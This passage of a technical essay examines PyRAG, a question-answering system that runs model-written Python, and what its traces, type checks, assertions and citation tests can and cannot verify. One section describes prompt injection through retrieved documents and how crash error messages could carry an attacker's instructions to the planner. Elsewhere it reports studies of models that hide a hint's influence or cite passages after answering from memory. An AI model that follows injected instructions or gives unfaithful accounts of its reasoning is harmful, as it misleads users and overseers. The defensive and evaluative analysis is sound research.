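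Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, make a similar distinction about prose reasoning. They call a chain of thought sufficient if it contains enough information to determine the answer. Formally, the uncertainty about the answer *A* given the chain of thought *C*, written H(*A* | *C*), should be low. They call it necessary if changing it would change the answer. They point out that a transcript alone can't establish necessity, because someone has to change the chain of thought and see whether the answer changes.

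Their concern is that a model may take a shortcut from the prompt to the answer, and this does happen. They gave two models questions with a misleading hint. When the hint changed the answer, Qwen3-8B acknowledged its influence in 89.4% of its chains of thought, and a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model in only 54.3%. These figures are for prose and don't measure PyRAG, but PyRAG's final prompt also puts the question next to the intermediate findings, so the same shortcut is possible there.

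A missing link supports a firmer conclusion because each `answer` call receives only its own prompt. If no chain of data or control dependencies leads from a value to a later step, the value can't have affected that step. For example, "Front Row" had no effect on the list of devices.

A missing link between two steps rules out only that the later step used the retrieved value, since the same fact can also reach that step through a model's memory. If a planner writes "Christopher Nolan" directly into a query, there is no link from the step that found his name, but the query is the same as it would be with one. The missing link shows that the query didn't use the evidence the system had found, not that the name is wrong.

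Repaired programs are a partial exception. After a crash, the planner receives an error message that often quotes the value that caused it. If a program tries to convert "unknown" into a date, for example, the message contains "unknown". The planner could copy a retrieved value from the message into its corrected program, where the value would look like something the planner had remembered.

### Changing a value and running the rest again

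Testing whether a value mattered takes an experiment called counterfactual replay. The person running it keeps the recorded values up to a chosen step, replaces the value from that step, and reruns only the later steps that depend on it. PyRAG's programs are ordinary Python, so the change takes one line:

```
john_birth = "September 13, 1979"
```

Only the final call has to run again. Hoyer, born in 1973, is now the older man, so the answer should change to "Jed Hoyer". If it stays the same, the answerer probably isn't using the date in the prompt.

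The replacement has to be a value that should change the answer. With a birth year of 1959, Henry would still be older, so we would learn nothing from an unchanged answer.

Even a well-chosen replacement can mislead when two values each guarantee the same answer. The *Freakonomics* program returned "no" because one film failed the documentary check and the other failed the American check. Changing only one of these replies to "yes" leaves the answer at "no" because the other film still fails, so the answer changes only if both replies change. Someone who changed one value at a time would conclude that none of the four replies mattered, even though Python computed the answer from those replies alone.

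That program combines its replies in Python, which gives the same result every time, so each replay needs only one run. A language model can give different replies to the same prompt. Korel and Laski mention that a program with this kind of variation can produce many traces from one input, but they assume it doesn't happen. An experiment with PyRAG has to account for this variation.

Rerunning the unchanged version as well shows how often the answer varies by chance. If the final call gives its original answer in nine out of ten unchanged reruns, then getting a different answer once after changing a date is weak evidence, because this would happen one time in ten even if the date had no effect. If three reruns with the changed date all gave answers different from the original, that would happen by chance only one time in a thousand. Holding every step that doesn't depend on the changed value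 at its recorded result also keeps variation in those steps from affecting the comparison.

Replays early in a chain are harder to interpret. If someone replaces Kinnairdy Castle with another castle, the next search returns different passages, and the number of storeys will probably change. That change shows that the castle's name affected the result, but the effect could have come through the new passages, the name in the answerer's prompt, or both. Separating them would require changing the name in the prompt while keeping the old passages.

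An unchanged answer can be ambiguous too. Jia and colleagues measured how far a model's answers shifted when it could no longer see its own chain of thought. They expected a larger shift in Qwen3-8B, which had acknowledged the hints more often, than in the DeepSeek model, but found a smaller one. One possible reason is that a model can sometimes reach the same answer without its written reasoning, even if it normally uses it. Similarly, an answerer might use Henry's birth date when the date agrees with its memory and answer from memory when it doesn't.

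### What PyRAG's trace leaves out

Slices and replays depend on a complete trace. According to the project page, PyRAG's trace records every retrieval, answer and variable, but the trace in the published pseudocode is incomplete, mainly for runs where something went wrong.

When the system repairs a crashed program, the new run returns its own trace, which replaces the old one. The user receives the final answer and the last trace, without the program that failed, the steps it completed or the error message. A reader therefore can't tell whether the planner fixed the crash by correcting a variable name or by looking up something else. (The pseudocode is slightly ambiguous. If both runs add to one shared list, the old steps survive, but nothing marks where the second run starts.)

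Variables from a failed run may persist after its trace is gone, because the pseudocode starts the Python interpreter once and uses it for every attempt. If the corrected program uses a variable that it does not set, Python will use the leftover value instead of raising an error. That value would then affect the answer, although no step in the remaining trace produced it.

The other gap occurs when an "unknown" answer triggers a wider search. The pseudocode stores the answer from the second attempt, but the program's document variable still holds the original five passages, not the ten from the wider search. The trace includes the new answer but not the earlier "unknown".

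Anyone who checks the answer against the document variable would therefore read passages in which the answerer had already failed to find it. They might conclude that the model made the answer up, when the support was in the other passages. A later step that uses the same variable also gets the original five passages.

In the published Formula One example, unlike in the pseudocode, the wider search replaces the contents of the document variable, as it should. The example and the pseudocode therefore can't both describe the system exactly.

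The repository's documentation doesn't resolve this. According to GasolSun36, a run returns the answer, the smaller questions, one program, one log of steps, and a single flag for whether the system widened a search. The flag doesn't identify which step, and the documentation lists no separate output for failed attempts. The log is supposed to cover every search and answer, so it may contain the ten passages even if the variable doesn't. Users who rely on the trace can test this by forcing a crash and an "unknown" answer, then checking what the log contains.

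Repairs and wider searches are common enough that these gaps affect a substantial minority of runs, the ones someone looking for errors would most want to inspect.

In ordinary runs, a reader can see which five passages the answerer received but not which it cited, because the pseudocode leaves out the citations. The example run in the repository doesn't show them either. The PyRAG paper's discussion of one failure describes what the answerer wrote before its answer, so at least some runs must have saved the full replies.

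## What running the program checks, and what it cannot

Shi and colleagues describe PyRAG as a "verifiable execution interface" for multi-hop questions, but running a program verifies much less than the phrase suggests. The table lists seven properties a good run should have, from weakest to strongest, and what checks each one in PyRAG.

| Property | Example of a violation | What checks it |
|---|---|---|
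| The code parses | a missing bracket | Python, before the run |
| Every name has a value | a query uses `castle` before any line sets it | Python, on reaching the line |
| Operations fit their types | subtracting one piece of text from another | Python, on reaching the line |
| Replies have the right format | a date in reply to a "who" question | only a request in the answerer's prompt |
| The plan fits the question | looking up devices for iTunes instead of Front Row | nothing |
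| The passages support each answer | a birth year that no passage contains | only a request in the answerer's prompt |
| The conclusion follows from the answers | naming the younger man as the older | Python, if the program makes the comparison itself |

Python could check the last property, whether the conclusion follows, more often than it does. The planner's rules give the final step to the answerer, so a program that obeys them never checks this.

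Python's type checks are also weak. If a planner compared the two birth dates in the Jed Hoyer program directly, as `jed_birth < john_birth`, Python would compare them alphabetically because both values are text. "December 7, 1973" comes before "September 13, 1949" because D comes before S. Python would raise no exception, and the program would wrongly conclude that Hoyer is older.

In practice, "verifiable" means that the program is well formed and that someone can rerun it from the saved code and trace. A program can meet both conditions and still give a false answer.

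An exception is useful evidence about an operation, because the same operation on the same values fails every time. It doesn't show whether the facts are right. The program that worked out Virginia Bruce's age extracts a four-digit year from each of two replies and subtracts one from the other. If one reply were "unknown", the extraction would fail and Python would raise an exception. If the reply were the wrong year, the program would run without an exception and return the wrong age. Even when the year is missing, the error message would mention only that an empty result has no `group` attribute, with no indication to the planner that a birth year is missing.

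### How many failures raise an exception?

In a sample of 100 HotpotQA questions, PyRAG repaired the program for about 5 and widened a search for about 20. Shi and colleagues conclude that missing evidence causes more reruns than malformed code does. The sample supports this, although with only 100 questions the true repair rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 11%. These figures don't measure how often PyRAG made mistakes, because a step that returns a wrong name triggers neither a repair nor a wider search.

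The researchers also sorted 100 wrong answers by cause and attributed about 5% to program errors. Runtime exceptions were less than a fifth of those. Multiplying the two shares gives an upper limit on the failures that involved an exception:

0.05 × 0.20 = 0.01

So fewer than one wrong answer in a hundred came from an exception. This figure is rough because the paper's numbers seem inconsistent. Five per cent of 100 is five program errors, and less than a fifth of five is less than one, yet the paper names four kinds of exception. If each kind occurred at least once, there were at least 21 program errors. The breakdown may come from a larger set of failures, although the paper says it covers the same sample. Either way, exceptions explain few of the wrong answers.

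One reason is that the sample contains only wrong final answers, so it leaves out crashes that the planner repaired on the way to a right answer. PyRAG gets about 66 in every 100 HotpotQA questions wrong under exact match. If fewer than 1% of those failures involve an exception, they make up less than one question in 100, while about five in 100 need a repair. Repair therefore seems to get nearly every crashed program running. Shi and colleagues don't report how many of the repaired programs then gave the right answer.

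The paper is inconsistent about which of the other program errors is most common. According to the main text, it is a program that runs but returns "unknown" because the answerer can't put together an answer from the passages. The appendix on limitations says it is a program with only one search for a question that needs several. Some cases could be both, since a program that searches once will often lack the evidence it needs. But the first error calls for a better answerer and the second for a better planner. Both are silent errors, because the program runs without an exception.

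### A city named "unknown"

One published failure shows how a silent error spreads. The question asks for the population, in the 2001 census, of the city in which Kirton End is located. The program first finds that Kirton End is in "Kirton, Lincolnshire". It then asks which city that is in, and the trouble starts:

```
city = answer(f"In what city is {locality}?", ctx_city)   # "unknown"
ctx_pop = retrieve(f"Population of {city} in the 2001 census")
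pop = answer(f"Population of {city} in the 2001 census?", ctx_pop)   # "12,790"
```

"Unknown" marks missing evidence, but Python treats it like any other text, so the next line searches for "Population of unknown in the 2001 census". The retriever returns its closest matches, however poor. The answerer finds a figure of 12,790 in them, which Shi and colleagues trace to an unrelated place.

The final prompt then gave the containing city as "unknown" and the population of "unknown" as 12,790. The answerer returned "12,790", but the reference answer is 35,124.

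The wider search couldn't prevent this, because the step that returned "unknown" already had ten passages and PyRAG retries only once. Nothing looked unusual after that. The query was for a population and the result was a number, so a format check would also have passed.

### A loop over letters

The other failure begins with a sensible plan. The question asks which of the sports agent Aaron Goodwin's clients was born on May 31, 1984. The program gets a list of clients and looks up each one's date of birth:

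```
clients = answer("List Aaron Goodwin's clients.", ctx_cli)
for name in clients:
    ctx = retrieve(f"When is the birthdate of {name}?")
    births[name] = answer(f"When is the birthdate of {name}?", ctx)
```

The planner treated `clients` as a list, but `answer` always returns text, in this case "LeBron James, Dwight Howard, Chris Webber" and so on. Looping over text in Python gives one character at a time, so the system searched for the birthdate of "L", then "e", then "B", and made more than 400 calls. Most replies were "unknown", and a few were dates that happened to be in the passages. The final answer was "None" instead of the correct one, Nate Robinson.

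Python allows looping over text, so the program raised no exception and triggered no repair. Yet Shi and colleagues cite this failure in their main text as typical of the wrong assumptions behind runtime exceptions. They are right that the mistake is obvious to anyone reading the trace, which shows hundreds of one-letter searches. But the system does not check for such a pattern. Even a limit of 50 calls per question would have stopped the loop.

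The suggested fix is to split the text at the commas with `.split(",")`. But the planner's rules forbid taking replies apart, and the repair prompt repeats the ban. A planner that follows the rules therefore can't write a working loop over a list it has to look up first. It would have to avoid the loop, perhaps by searching for a client of Goodwin's with that birthday.

### Declaring the type of a reply

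A better fix would be to let the planner declare that a call must return a list. *LACUNA* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar system in Scala, which has stricter types than Python. A program requests a value of a stated type, such as a list of strings, and a language model writes the code to produce it. The compiler checks that code against the surrounding program before any of it runs. If the code uses a name that doesn't exist or produces the wrong type, the system rejects all of it and sends the errors back to the model.

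Rejecting the whole piece of code matters when an early line changes something. In one LACUNA example, the model's code subtracts 50 from a balance of 100 and then returns text where the program needs a number. LACUNA rejects the code, so the balance stays at 100. Python's `exec` function, which PyRAG uses, would carry out the subtraction before any error occurred. PyRAG doesn't manage bank balances, but a late crash wastes the searches already run and can leave old values behind for the repaired program.

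Code that passes the type check often still gives a wrong answer. On BrowseComp-Plus, a set of difficult search questions, the compiler rejected only 8.6% of the model's code, but the system answered 27.1% of the questions correctly. Most of the wrong answers must have come from code that had passed.

Declaring a type for `clients` would have prevented the loop over letters only if the planner had chosen the right type. Scala also allows a loop over the characters of a text, so declaring `clients` as text would have produced the same useless searches.

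Types can also record where a value came from. In *Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026), a model writes Haskell programs that build a bibliography. Only a function that fetches entries from DBLP, a database of computer science papers, can create values of type "trusted entry", and the function that writes to the bibliography accepts only that type. If the model makes up a reference, the type checker rejects the program before it runs.

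A similar rule might have caught the Apple Remote error. If searches accepted only names taken from the question or an earlier answer, "iTunes" would have been rejected as the wrong type. But the type guarantees only where a value came from. An entry from DBLP can be for the wrong paper, and a name the answerer remembered would have the same type as one it read in a passage.

Typed calls have a further limit that affects PyRAG directly. Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026), in *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, asked models to count records in nine public research databases, using documentation that misnamed one filter. Many databases ignore a filter they don't recognise and return a count that is far too large. Without protection, 89.8% of the answers were wrong. Strict types for each call's parameters reduced this to 28.6% by ruling out the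 misnamed filter.

Type checking can't check a filter written inside a text query, and databases that take filters this way accounted for most of the errors that remained under the researchers' own method. All of PyRAG's searches are text queries, so a type checker would accept "When is the birthdate of L?" just as it would accept "When was Jed Hoyer born?"

### Assertions

An assertion is a condition that a program tests while it runs. It can apply to a value's content as well as its type, for example by requiring a year to have four digits or a name to be longer than one letter.

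Singhvi, Shetty and colleagues (2023), in *DSPy Assertions*, added two assertions to a program that searches twice for each HotpotQA question. Each query had to be under 100 characters and differ from earlier ones. If a query failed, the system showed it to the model with an error message and asked for another. After too many failures, a strict assertion would stop the program. They used a softer version, which logs a warning and continues.

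Assertions can easily check that queries are short and distinct, but such queries don't make an answer correct. With GPT-3.5, the share of assertions passed rose from 66.2% to 88.0%, while the share of correct answers rose only from 41.6% to 43.0%. That is seven more correct answers on 500 test questions, which could easily be chance.

The assertions helped more when Singhvi and colleagues used them to choose worked examples for the prompts. Accuracy was 46.2% with these examples and 40.4% with examples chosen without assertions. They had noticed that the usual method sometimes picked runs that reached the right answer through wrong intermediate steps. PyRAG-RL's reward has the same weakness because it scores only the final answer, and assertions could filter out some such runs with little extra computation.

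### Stopping when evidence is missing

For the Kirton End question, PyRAG received the reply "unknown", which was enough warning not to answer. The word appeared in the final prompt, but the answerer gave a number anyway. Dip and colleagues found that this is common, and that the remedy is to take the decision about whether to answer away from the model.

In their main experiment, agents counted how many of 400 catalogue records met certain conditions, while the server gave wrong counts without reporting an error. The researchers detected this by checking whether related counts added up. If 100 records meet condition A, then the number of those that also meet B and the number that don't must add up to 100. A server that ignores B returns 100 for both counts, which add up to 200.

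They then varied what happened after a failed check. Averaged over seven models, the shares of wrong answers were:

| Response to a failed check | Wrong answers |
|---|---|
| No check | 74.0% |
| Warn the model | 70.1% |
| Warn the model and allow "cannot be determined" | 18.2% |
| Withhold the number | 1.7% |

The warning alone had almost no effect. Allowing the model to give no answer helped a lot on average, but the error rate still ranged from 0% to 59% depending on the model. Withholding the number kept the error rate below 4% for every model, but the system then mostly gave no answer, and correct answers fell from 16.4% to 2.4%.

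PyRAG could withhold a missing value with a small change to its `answer` function, sketched here:

```
reply = ask_model(query, docs)
if reply == "unknown":
    reply = ask_model(query, wider_search(query))
if reply == "unknown":
    raise MissingEvidence(query)
```

The last two lines turn a silent error into an exception. The program would stop before searching for the population of "unknown", and the existing repair process would send the planner the unanswered question. The planner could then look for the city another way.

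The planner might avoid the exception by filling in a city from memory. The exception could also stop a program that doesn't need the missing reply. In the *Freakonomics* program, for example, a single "no" settles the answer even if another reply is "unknown". And the test depends on exact wording, so it could miss a reply such as "the passages don't name a city".

Shi and colleagues suggest replacing the sentinel with a structured return type. This would solve the wording problem, but Python would still let a program insert `None`, its marker for a missing value, into a query and search for the population of "None". Haskell is stricter and requires a program to handle the missing case before joining a possibly missing value to text.

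The benchmarks give developers little reason to add such a guard. Under exact match, "unknown" and "12,790" both score zero for the Kirton End question, although "unknown" would be much better for a user. The answerer's instructions allow "unknown" when it has passages, but the prompt for the final call, which should have no passages, doesn't offer that option.

### Comparing the plan with the question

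None of these checks would detect a program that searches only once for a question that needs two facts. Shi and colleagues suggest estimating how complex a plan should be, and other systems already do this in simple ways. The prompt in *D²Plan* (2026) gives two to five as a reasonable number of smaller questions, and *Don't Lose Entities from Retrieval to Generation* (2026) describes a system that predicts the number needed for each question.

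PyRAG could use such a prediction as a minimum and reject programs that make fewer searches. It would have to count the searches that ran, not the lines that call `retrieve`, because the *Freakonomics* program makes four searches from one line. A minimum would reject some good programs, since one search can return two facts. It would also accept the Apple Remote program, which makes two searches, and the loop over letters.

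Kim, Park and Han check the content of the plan. In Hi-Q, a language model puts the two smaller questions back together and compares the result with the original question. If they don't match, the model corrects the smaller questions. This could catch the Apple Remote error, since the original question doesn't mention iTunes. But a model that has wrongly learned that the remote was designed for iTunes might accept the plan.

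More formal methods have the same difficulty. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) checks a Python plan before any of it runs. It translates the plan into a diagram of all the states the plan can pass through, and a program called a model checker tests every path against a set of rules. One rule requires a plan that opens an incident ticket to later resolve the ticket or pass it on. A similar rule for PyRAG could require at least two searches on every path to the final answer.

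The method proves that a plan obeys the rules, but someone still has to write rules that capture what the user wants. In a test on 97 office, banking and travel tasks, 64 plans passed the security checks of both CaMeLoT and the system it extends, but 22 of them, about a third, didn't do what the user had asked. Nikolaou and colleagues expect a stronger planning model to do better.

A language model also extracts rules from the user's request, and ordinary code translates them into logic. This helps with the wording of the rules but doesn't guarantee that the model interpreted the request correctly, so the check compares one model's interpretation of the request with another's.

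### Untrusted code and untrusted documents

PyRAG raises a related security problem because it runs code that a language model has just written. GasolSun36 recommends a sandbox that runs the code in a separate process, restricts Python's built-in functions, limits its resources, and gives it access only to `retrieve` and `answer`.

Documents can also contain prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in the text in the hope that a language model will follow them. One defence is to fix the program's steps before the system reads any documents. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an assistant that emails the day's schedule to the user's boss. If the assistant writes its program before reading the calendar, a malicious entry can't add a step or change the recipient, but it can still change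 the text of the email.

Google DeepMind's CaMeL (2025), which CaMeLoT extends, adds protection for the values. As Nikolaou and colleagues describe it, one model sees only the user's request and writes the program, while a second model reads the untrusted text and has no access to tools. The interpreter labels each value with its source and with who may read it, and blocks any call that breaks a policy. For example, it can refuse to change a password to one that didn't come from the user.

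PyRAG's planner similarly writes the program before any search, and its answerer can't search or run code. A hostile passage therefore can't add steps to a running program, but it can give the wrong name for the castle that David Gregory inherited, and the next search will use that name. CaMeL's labels would help only a little, because PyRAG's intermediate answers are supposed to come from documents. A policy that blocked values from documents would also block the second search in every bridge question.

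Repair weakens the division, because the error message sent to the planner after a crash can quote retrieved text. An attacker who could trigger such a crash might use it to get instructions to the planner. Sending only the error type and line number would prevent this, but the planner would have less information to fix ordinary mistakes.

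## The language model calls inside the program

Python treats PyRAG's `answer` as a function from text to text. A neural network reads the passages, so Python can't check whether they support the reply.

Some of the multi-hop reasoning can also happen inside a single call. The worked example in the answerer's prompt combines a passage about a story's narrator with another about the voice actor. It returns only "Ted Mosby", so in a program the call would look like a lookup of one fact.

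### What a call returns

PyRAG's answerer works in evidence mode when a call includes passages and in aggregation mode when it doesn't. Either way, the program receives only the short answer, without the model's reasoning or citations.

The sample log that GasolSun36 published leaves these out as well. For Hoyer's birth date this hardly matters, because the date is at the start of the top passage. For a harder question, a reader would have to search five passages for a fact whose location the model had already given. Saving the full reply would fix this without any extra model calls.

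### Right inputs and a wrong answer

In one of PyRAG's published failures, the question was which writer was from England, Henry Roth or Robert Erskine Childers. The program checked each man separately and got "no" for Roth and "yes" for Childers. The final prompt listed both answers and repeated the original question, but the answerer returned "Neither".

Shi and colleagues conclude that the model misread its inputs. The trace makes the contradiction easy to see, but the contradiction may have another cause. The planner broke a rule by including the passages about Childers in the final call, which put the answerer in evidence mode. In that mode it was instructed to use only the passages, which meant ignoring the two replies. Childers was born in London but grew up largely in Ireland, so passages about him might support either answer, although the same passages had produced a "yes" one step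 earlier. Running the final call again without passages would help separate the two explanations. The Apple Remote and Kirton End programs also include passages in their final calls, so at least three of the five published failures break this rule.

Python could have chosen the name itself:

```
replies = {"Henry Roth": henry, "Robert Erskine Childers": childers}
final = [name for name, reply in replies.items() if reply == "yes"][0]
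```

This gives "Robert Erskine Childers". If neither reply were "yes", the list would be empty and Python would raise an exception, which would at least trigger a repair.

In another failure, the question was whether Northwestern University and Middlebury College are both private schools. They are, and the program got "yes" for each. But the final answer was "No", and the model's reasoning described both as public institutions.

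According to Shi and colleagues, the model flipped the two values. However, the program made the replies harder to interpret than necessary. The planner had left the word "private" out of the facts, so after Python filled in the replies, the prompt began "Given: Northwestern University is yes, Middlebury College is yes." The model could still have worked out what the replies meant, because the question that followed included "private".

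The suggested fix is to have Python return "yes" if every reply is "yes" and "no" otherwise. This would have given the right answer here, but the planner's rules require the final step to call the model. The fix would also turn an "unknown" into a "no", so missing evidence would look like a definite answer.

### Virginia Bruce's age

The program for Virginia Bruce's age in *Let Freedom Ring* breaks the planner's rules by doing the last step in Python. It subtracts 1910 from 1939 to get 29, which matches the reference answer. Under the rules, the language model would have to do this subtraction.

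The subtraction is exact, but Bruce wasn't 29. She was born on September 29, 1910, and the release date in TCM's *Let Freedom Ring*, the American film channel's page about the film, is February 24, 1939. Her birthday was still seven months away, so the correct calculation is:

1939 − 1910 − 1 = 28

If "starred" refers to the filming, which TCM dates to 1938, she was 27 or 28.

Python can calculate ages correctly from full dates, but the program had queried only the years. Running the code couldn't reveal this mistake in the choice of questions. Exact match couldn't either, because the benchmark has the same wrong age, so the correct answer, 28, would have scored zero.

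### How often does the model misread the right passage?

Gu measured this on 500 development questions from MuSiQue for SupportChain, the system that fills earlier answers into a list of smaller questions. For each wrong run, Gu used the benchmark's breakdown of the question to find the first step without a correct answer. In 5.2% of all questions, the search had missed the passage needed for that step. In 33.2%, the search had found the passage but the model hadn't got the right answer from it. Gu calls this a failure of binding, which turns a passage into an intermediate answer. On another 500 questions, these rates were 6.8% and 28.4%.

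The 33.2%, or 166 questions, overstates how often the model misread a passage. In 65 of them, the model took its answer from the right passage, but the answer differed from the reference, usually only in wording or level of detail. In another 32, the plan had a different number of steps from the benchmark's. Excluding both groups leaves 69 questions, or 13.8%, still more than twice the 26 where the search failed.

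Missing passages seem to matter more in PyRAG than in SupportChain. Shi and colleagues blame them for about half of the 100 wrong HotpotQA answers they examined, although a caption in their paper conflicts with this by attributing about 95% of the failures to the answerer. On HotpotQA, most of SupportChain's wrong answers came when the model had all the necessary passages. SupportChain's searches were easier because its collections were smaller, which probably explains much of the difference. If PyRAG's retriever improved, a larger share of its remaining errors would probably come from the `answer` calls.

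### Checking a quotation

At each step, SupportChain's model has to return the number of a passage, one sentence copied from it, and the shortest possible answer. It also labels the sentence "explicit" if it states the answer and "implied" if it only suggests it. If PyRAG's answerer returned the same things, Python could make two checks without another model:

```
assert quote in docs[number - 1]   # the sentence is in the passage
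assert reply in quote              # the answer is in the sentence
```

The second check wouldn't work for "yes" and "no" answers, which rarely appear in the sentence that supports them.

Across five benchmarks, SupportChain's model quoted a sentence word for word from the cited passage in 95% to 99% of steps. On MuSiQue, runs that finished with only genuine quotations averaged 64.4 F1, compared with 23.8 for the rest, so a missing or altered quotation is a useful warning that the answer may be wrong. Genuine quotations don't guarantee a correct answer, though, and on HotpotQA the gap was much smaller, at 76.9 against 67.2.

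One of Gu's examples shows how a genuine quotation can fail to support an answer. The question asks where Mary's betrothed was born, and the reference answer is Nazareth. The model identified him as Joseph, asked where Joseph was born, and returned "Fairview, Kentucky". The sentence it quoted is about Jefferson Davis, the president of the Confederacy, but it would pass both checks because it is in the passage and contains that answer. Requiring the sentence to mention Joseph would catch this error, but it would also reject many good sentences that begin with "he".

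A quotation can also support the answer to the wrong question. One run that was meant to find the paternal grandmother of the third Baron Rodney looked up the second baron's wife instead of his mother, though every sentence it quoted was genuine.

### Does the passage imply the answer?

A stricter check turns the question and answer into a statement, such as "Joseph, Mary's betrothed, was born in Fairview, Kentucky", and uses another model to test whether the passage implies it. A passage about Jefferson Davis doesn't imply that statement, so this check should catch the error.

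A strict judge may reject answers that the benchmark accepts, as another of Gu's examples suggests. The question is whom the leader visiting Ukraine met on November 22. The run that scored full marks correctly identified the visitor as Gorbachev and answered "Pope John Paul II". But its last step relied on a sentence that dates a meeting between the two men to November 26. The model labelled this sentence "implied". A strict judge would probably reject the sentence as evidence, and therefore reject the answer.

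The judge may also be biased. In *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026), nine models turned short lists of facts, some true and some false, into sentences, and other models judged how faithfully each text followed its list. Kimi K3 rated the texts based on false facts 0.049 points lower than those based on true facts, about 1% of the scale. On the same texts, the gap was 0.177 points with DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview as the judge. Compared with human raters, the judges were slightly more generous to texts based on true facts.

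A judge with this bias could accept Hoyer's correct birth date as supported by a passage that doesn't contain it. Using a different model as the judge wouldn't remove the problem if both models have memorized the date.

### Citations added afterwards

Even when a passage implies the answer, the model may not have used it. It can answer from memory and then cite a passage that happens to agree. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) distinguishes a correct citation from a faithful one, in which the cited document influenced the statement.

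Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, tested this with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which PyRAG uses as its answerer. The model answered questions from five passages and cited one passage after each sentence. The researchers then copied four consecutive words from one of its sentences to the end of a passage that it hadn't cited for that sentence. They left the originally cited passage in place and asked the question again.

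In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited a passage about Ledger. When the researchers added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited that summary instead.

The citation moved in this way for 14.0% of the claims on Natural Questions, 9.1% and 14.8% on two other sets of questions about Wikipedia, and 2.9% on a set built from web pages. Without the four added words, the prompt is identical to the original and produces the same citations, so those words must have caused the moves.

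Khan and Bhuyan put the rate for Wikipedia questions at roughly one in seven, but their three sets together give 145 moves in 1,123 claims, closer to one in eight. Some of the moves may also be less careless than they seem, since a passage about the Joker that ends with "Heath Ledger plays the" comes close to stating the claim. The test could also miss some unfaithful citations, because a citation that doesn't move doesn't prove that the model used the passage.

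PyRAG's answerer cites passages in its reasoning, before it gives the answer, so its citations could move at a different rate. PyRAG-RL's reward depends only on the final answer, and training for accuracy probably wouldn't lower that rate much. Khan and Bhuyan tested three search agents that other groups had trained from the same model with rewards for correct answers. The agents' citations moved about as often as the original model's, and one agent did slightly worse. The experiment was large enough to detect a change of about seven percentage points.

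### Removing or changing the passage

A more direct way to check whether a model is answering from memory is to remove the evidence. *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* (2026) proposes asking each question twice, once with passages that contain the answer and once with passages that don't. A faithful model answers correctly the first time and declines to answer the second time.

For the Jed Hoyer program, this means removing every passage that gives his birth date and calling `answer` again. The reply should be "unknown". If it is still "December 7, 1973", the model probably learned the date in training. The correct date in the original run is then poor evidence that the model took it from the passage, although it may have.

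Another option is to change the fact in the passages. *Search From the Start* (2026) introduces QueryLM, a model whose pretraining includes searching, and tests it with passages that give Albert Einstein's birth year as 1889 instead of 1879. The altered passages increased QueryLM's preference for the false year more than they did for the comparison models, but when no passages were provided, QueryLM did worse than those models. This suggests that developers can train a model to rely more on the text it is given, though perhaps its recall of facts from training gets worse.

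*DeepStress* (Rousseau, Damnati and Béchet, 2026) replaced the search tool used by search agents with a language model that wrote a new document for each query. In one condition, the model was told to include severe factual errors in every document. The agents still answered many HotpotQA questions correctly, which the researchers attribute to memory. A few documents may have contained the true facts anyway, since human annotators agreed with the intended true or false label only 85.5% of the time.

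PyRAG wasn't among the twelve systems in this test, but most of its published examples come from HotpotQA. If PyRAG's answerer did the same, the trace would contain a false passage followed by a correct answer, and exact match would count this as a success. Kim and colleagues point out that a stronger model remembers more of the answers, which makes accuracy a weaker measure of the searches.

Altering passages is harder when a question needs several facts. Replacing Kinnairdy Castle with an invented castle also requires a passage giving the invented castle's number of storeys, or the next step would fail for lack of evidence. *CRiT-QA* (2026) therefore keeps the original question and replaces the whole chain of supporting evidence. *MemoReason* (2026) adds that the true and invented versions should match in every other way. If the invented passages are harder to read, the model could do worse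 on them for reasons unrelated to memory.

Memory doesn't always override the prompt. In the experiment with true and false facts, the models followed false facts almost as faithfully as true ones, according to the main judge. PyRAG's aggregation calls resemble that task because the facts are short and already in the prompt, although the model must also answer a question. Telling the models to treat the false facts as authoritative didn't reduce the small gap between false and true facts, so PyRAG's instruction to use only the passages may not prevent reliance on memory either.

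### Repeating the question

The remaining check is to answer the question several times and compare the results. SupportChain's full method does this with four runs. Three follow a plan step by step, and one reads the top five passages. All four agreed on 40.1% of MuSiQue questions, and its answers to those questions averaged 81.1 F1. When the runs disagreed, the average was 50.9.

Agreement is a weaker sign of a correct answer on PopQA, where the runs agreed on 83.9% of questions but averaged only 63.0 F1 on those questions. All four runs use the same model and search the same collection, so they can easily make the same mistake.

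Gu also estimates the reliability of each step-by-step run from its trace. The estimate comes from a logistic regression, a standard formula that turns a weighted sum into a probability:

r = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + w₁x₁ + … + w₁₆x₁₆))

The sixteen values of *x* are features of the trace, such as whether every step produced an answer, how many quotations are genuine, how highly the retriever ranked the cited passages, and how many steps the plan has. Gu fitted the weights *w* and the constant *b* on 1,500 training questions with known answers from each benchmark, though 100 worked about as well. Calculating *r* doesn't require a language model.

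The estimates were reasonably well calibrated, so runs with an estimated reliability of 0.8 were right about 80% of the time. The average gap between the estimate and the actual success rate was 7.0 percentage points on MuSiQue, 6.4 on 2WikiMultihopQA and 2.8 on HotpotQA. But the weights don't always transfer between datasets. Using the MuSiQue weights on 2WikiMultihopQA lowered the full method's score by 7.5 points.

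Gu removed the features in groups and refitted the model each time to find out which ones mattered. The most useful group records whether the run completed every step and whether the last step's answer matched the one from the final reading of the passages. Removing it lowered F1 on MuSiQue by 1.7 points. Removing the features based on quotations didn't lower the score on any of the three multi-hop benchmarks, probably partly because nearly all the quotations are genuine and so do little to distinguish good runs from bad ones. The quotations are still useful to a person checking a step.

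SupportChain then combines the reliabilities of all the runs that gave the same answer:

support = 1 − (1 − r₁)(1 − r₂)(1 − r₃)…

This formula treats the runs as independent, which they aren't. In the example about Mary's betrothed, the three step-by-step runs all answered "Fairview, Kentucky", each with a reliability of only 0.34. Their combined support was 1 − 0.66³, or 0.71. The fourth run's response, that the text didn't mention the answer, had a support of 0.46, so SupportChain returned "Fairview, Kentucky".

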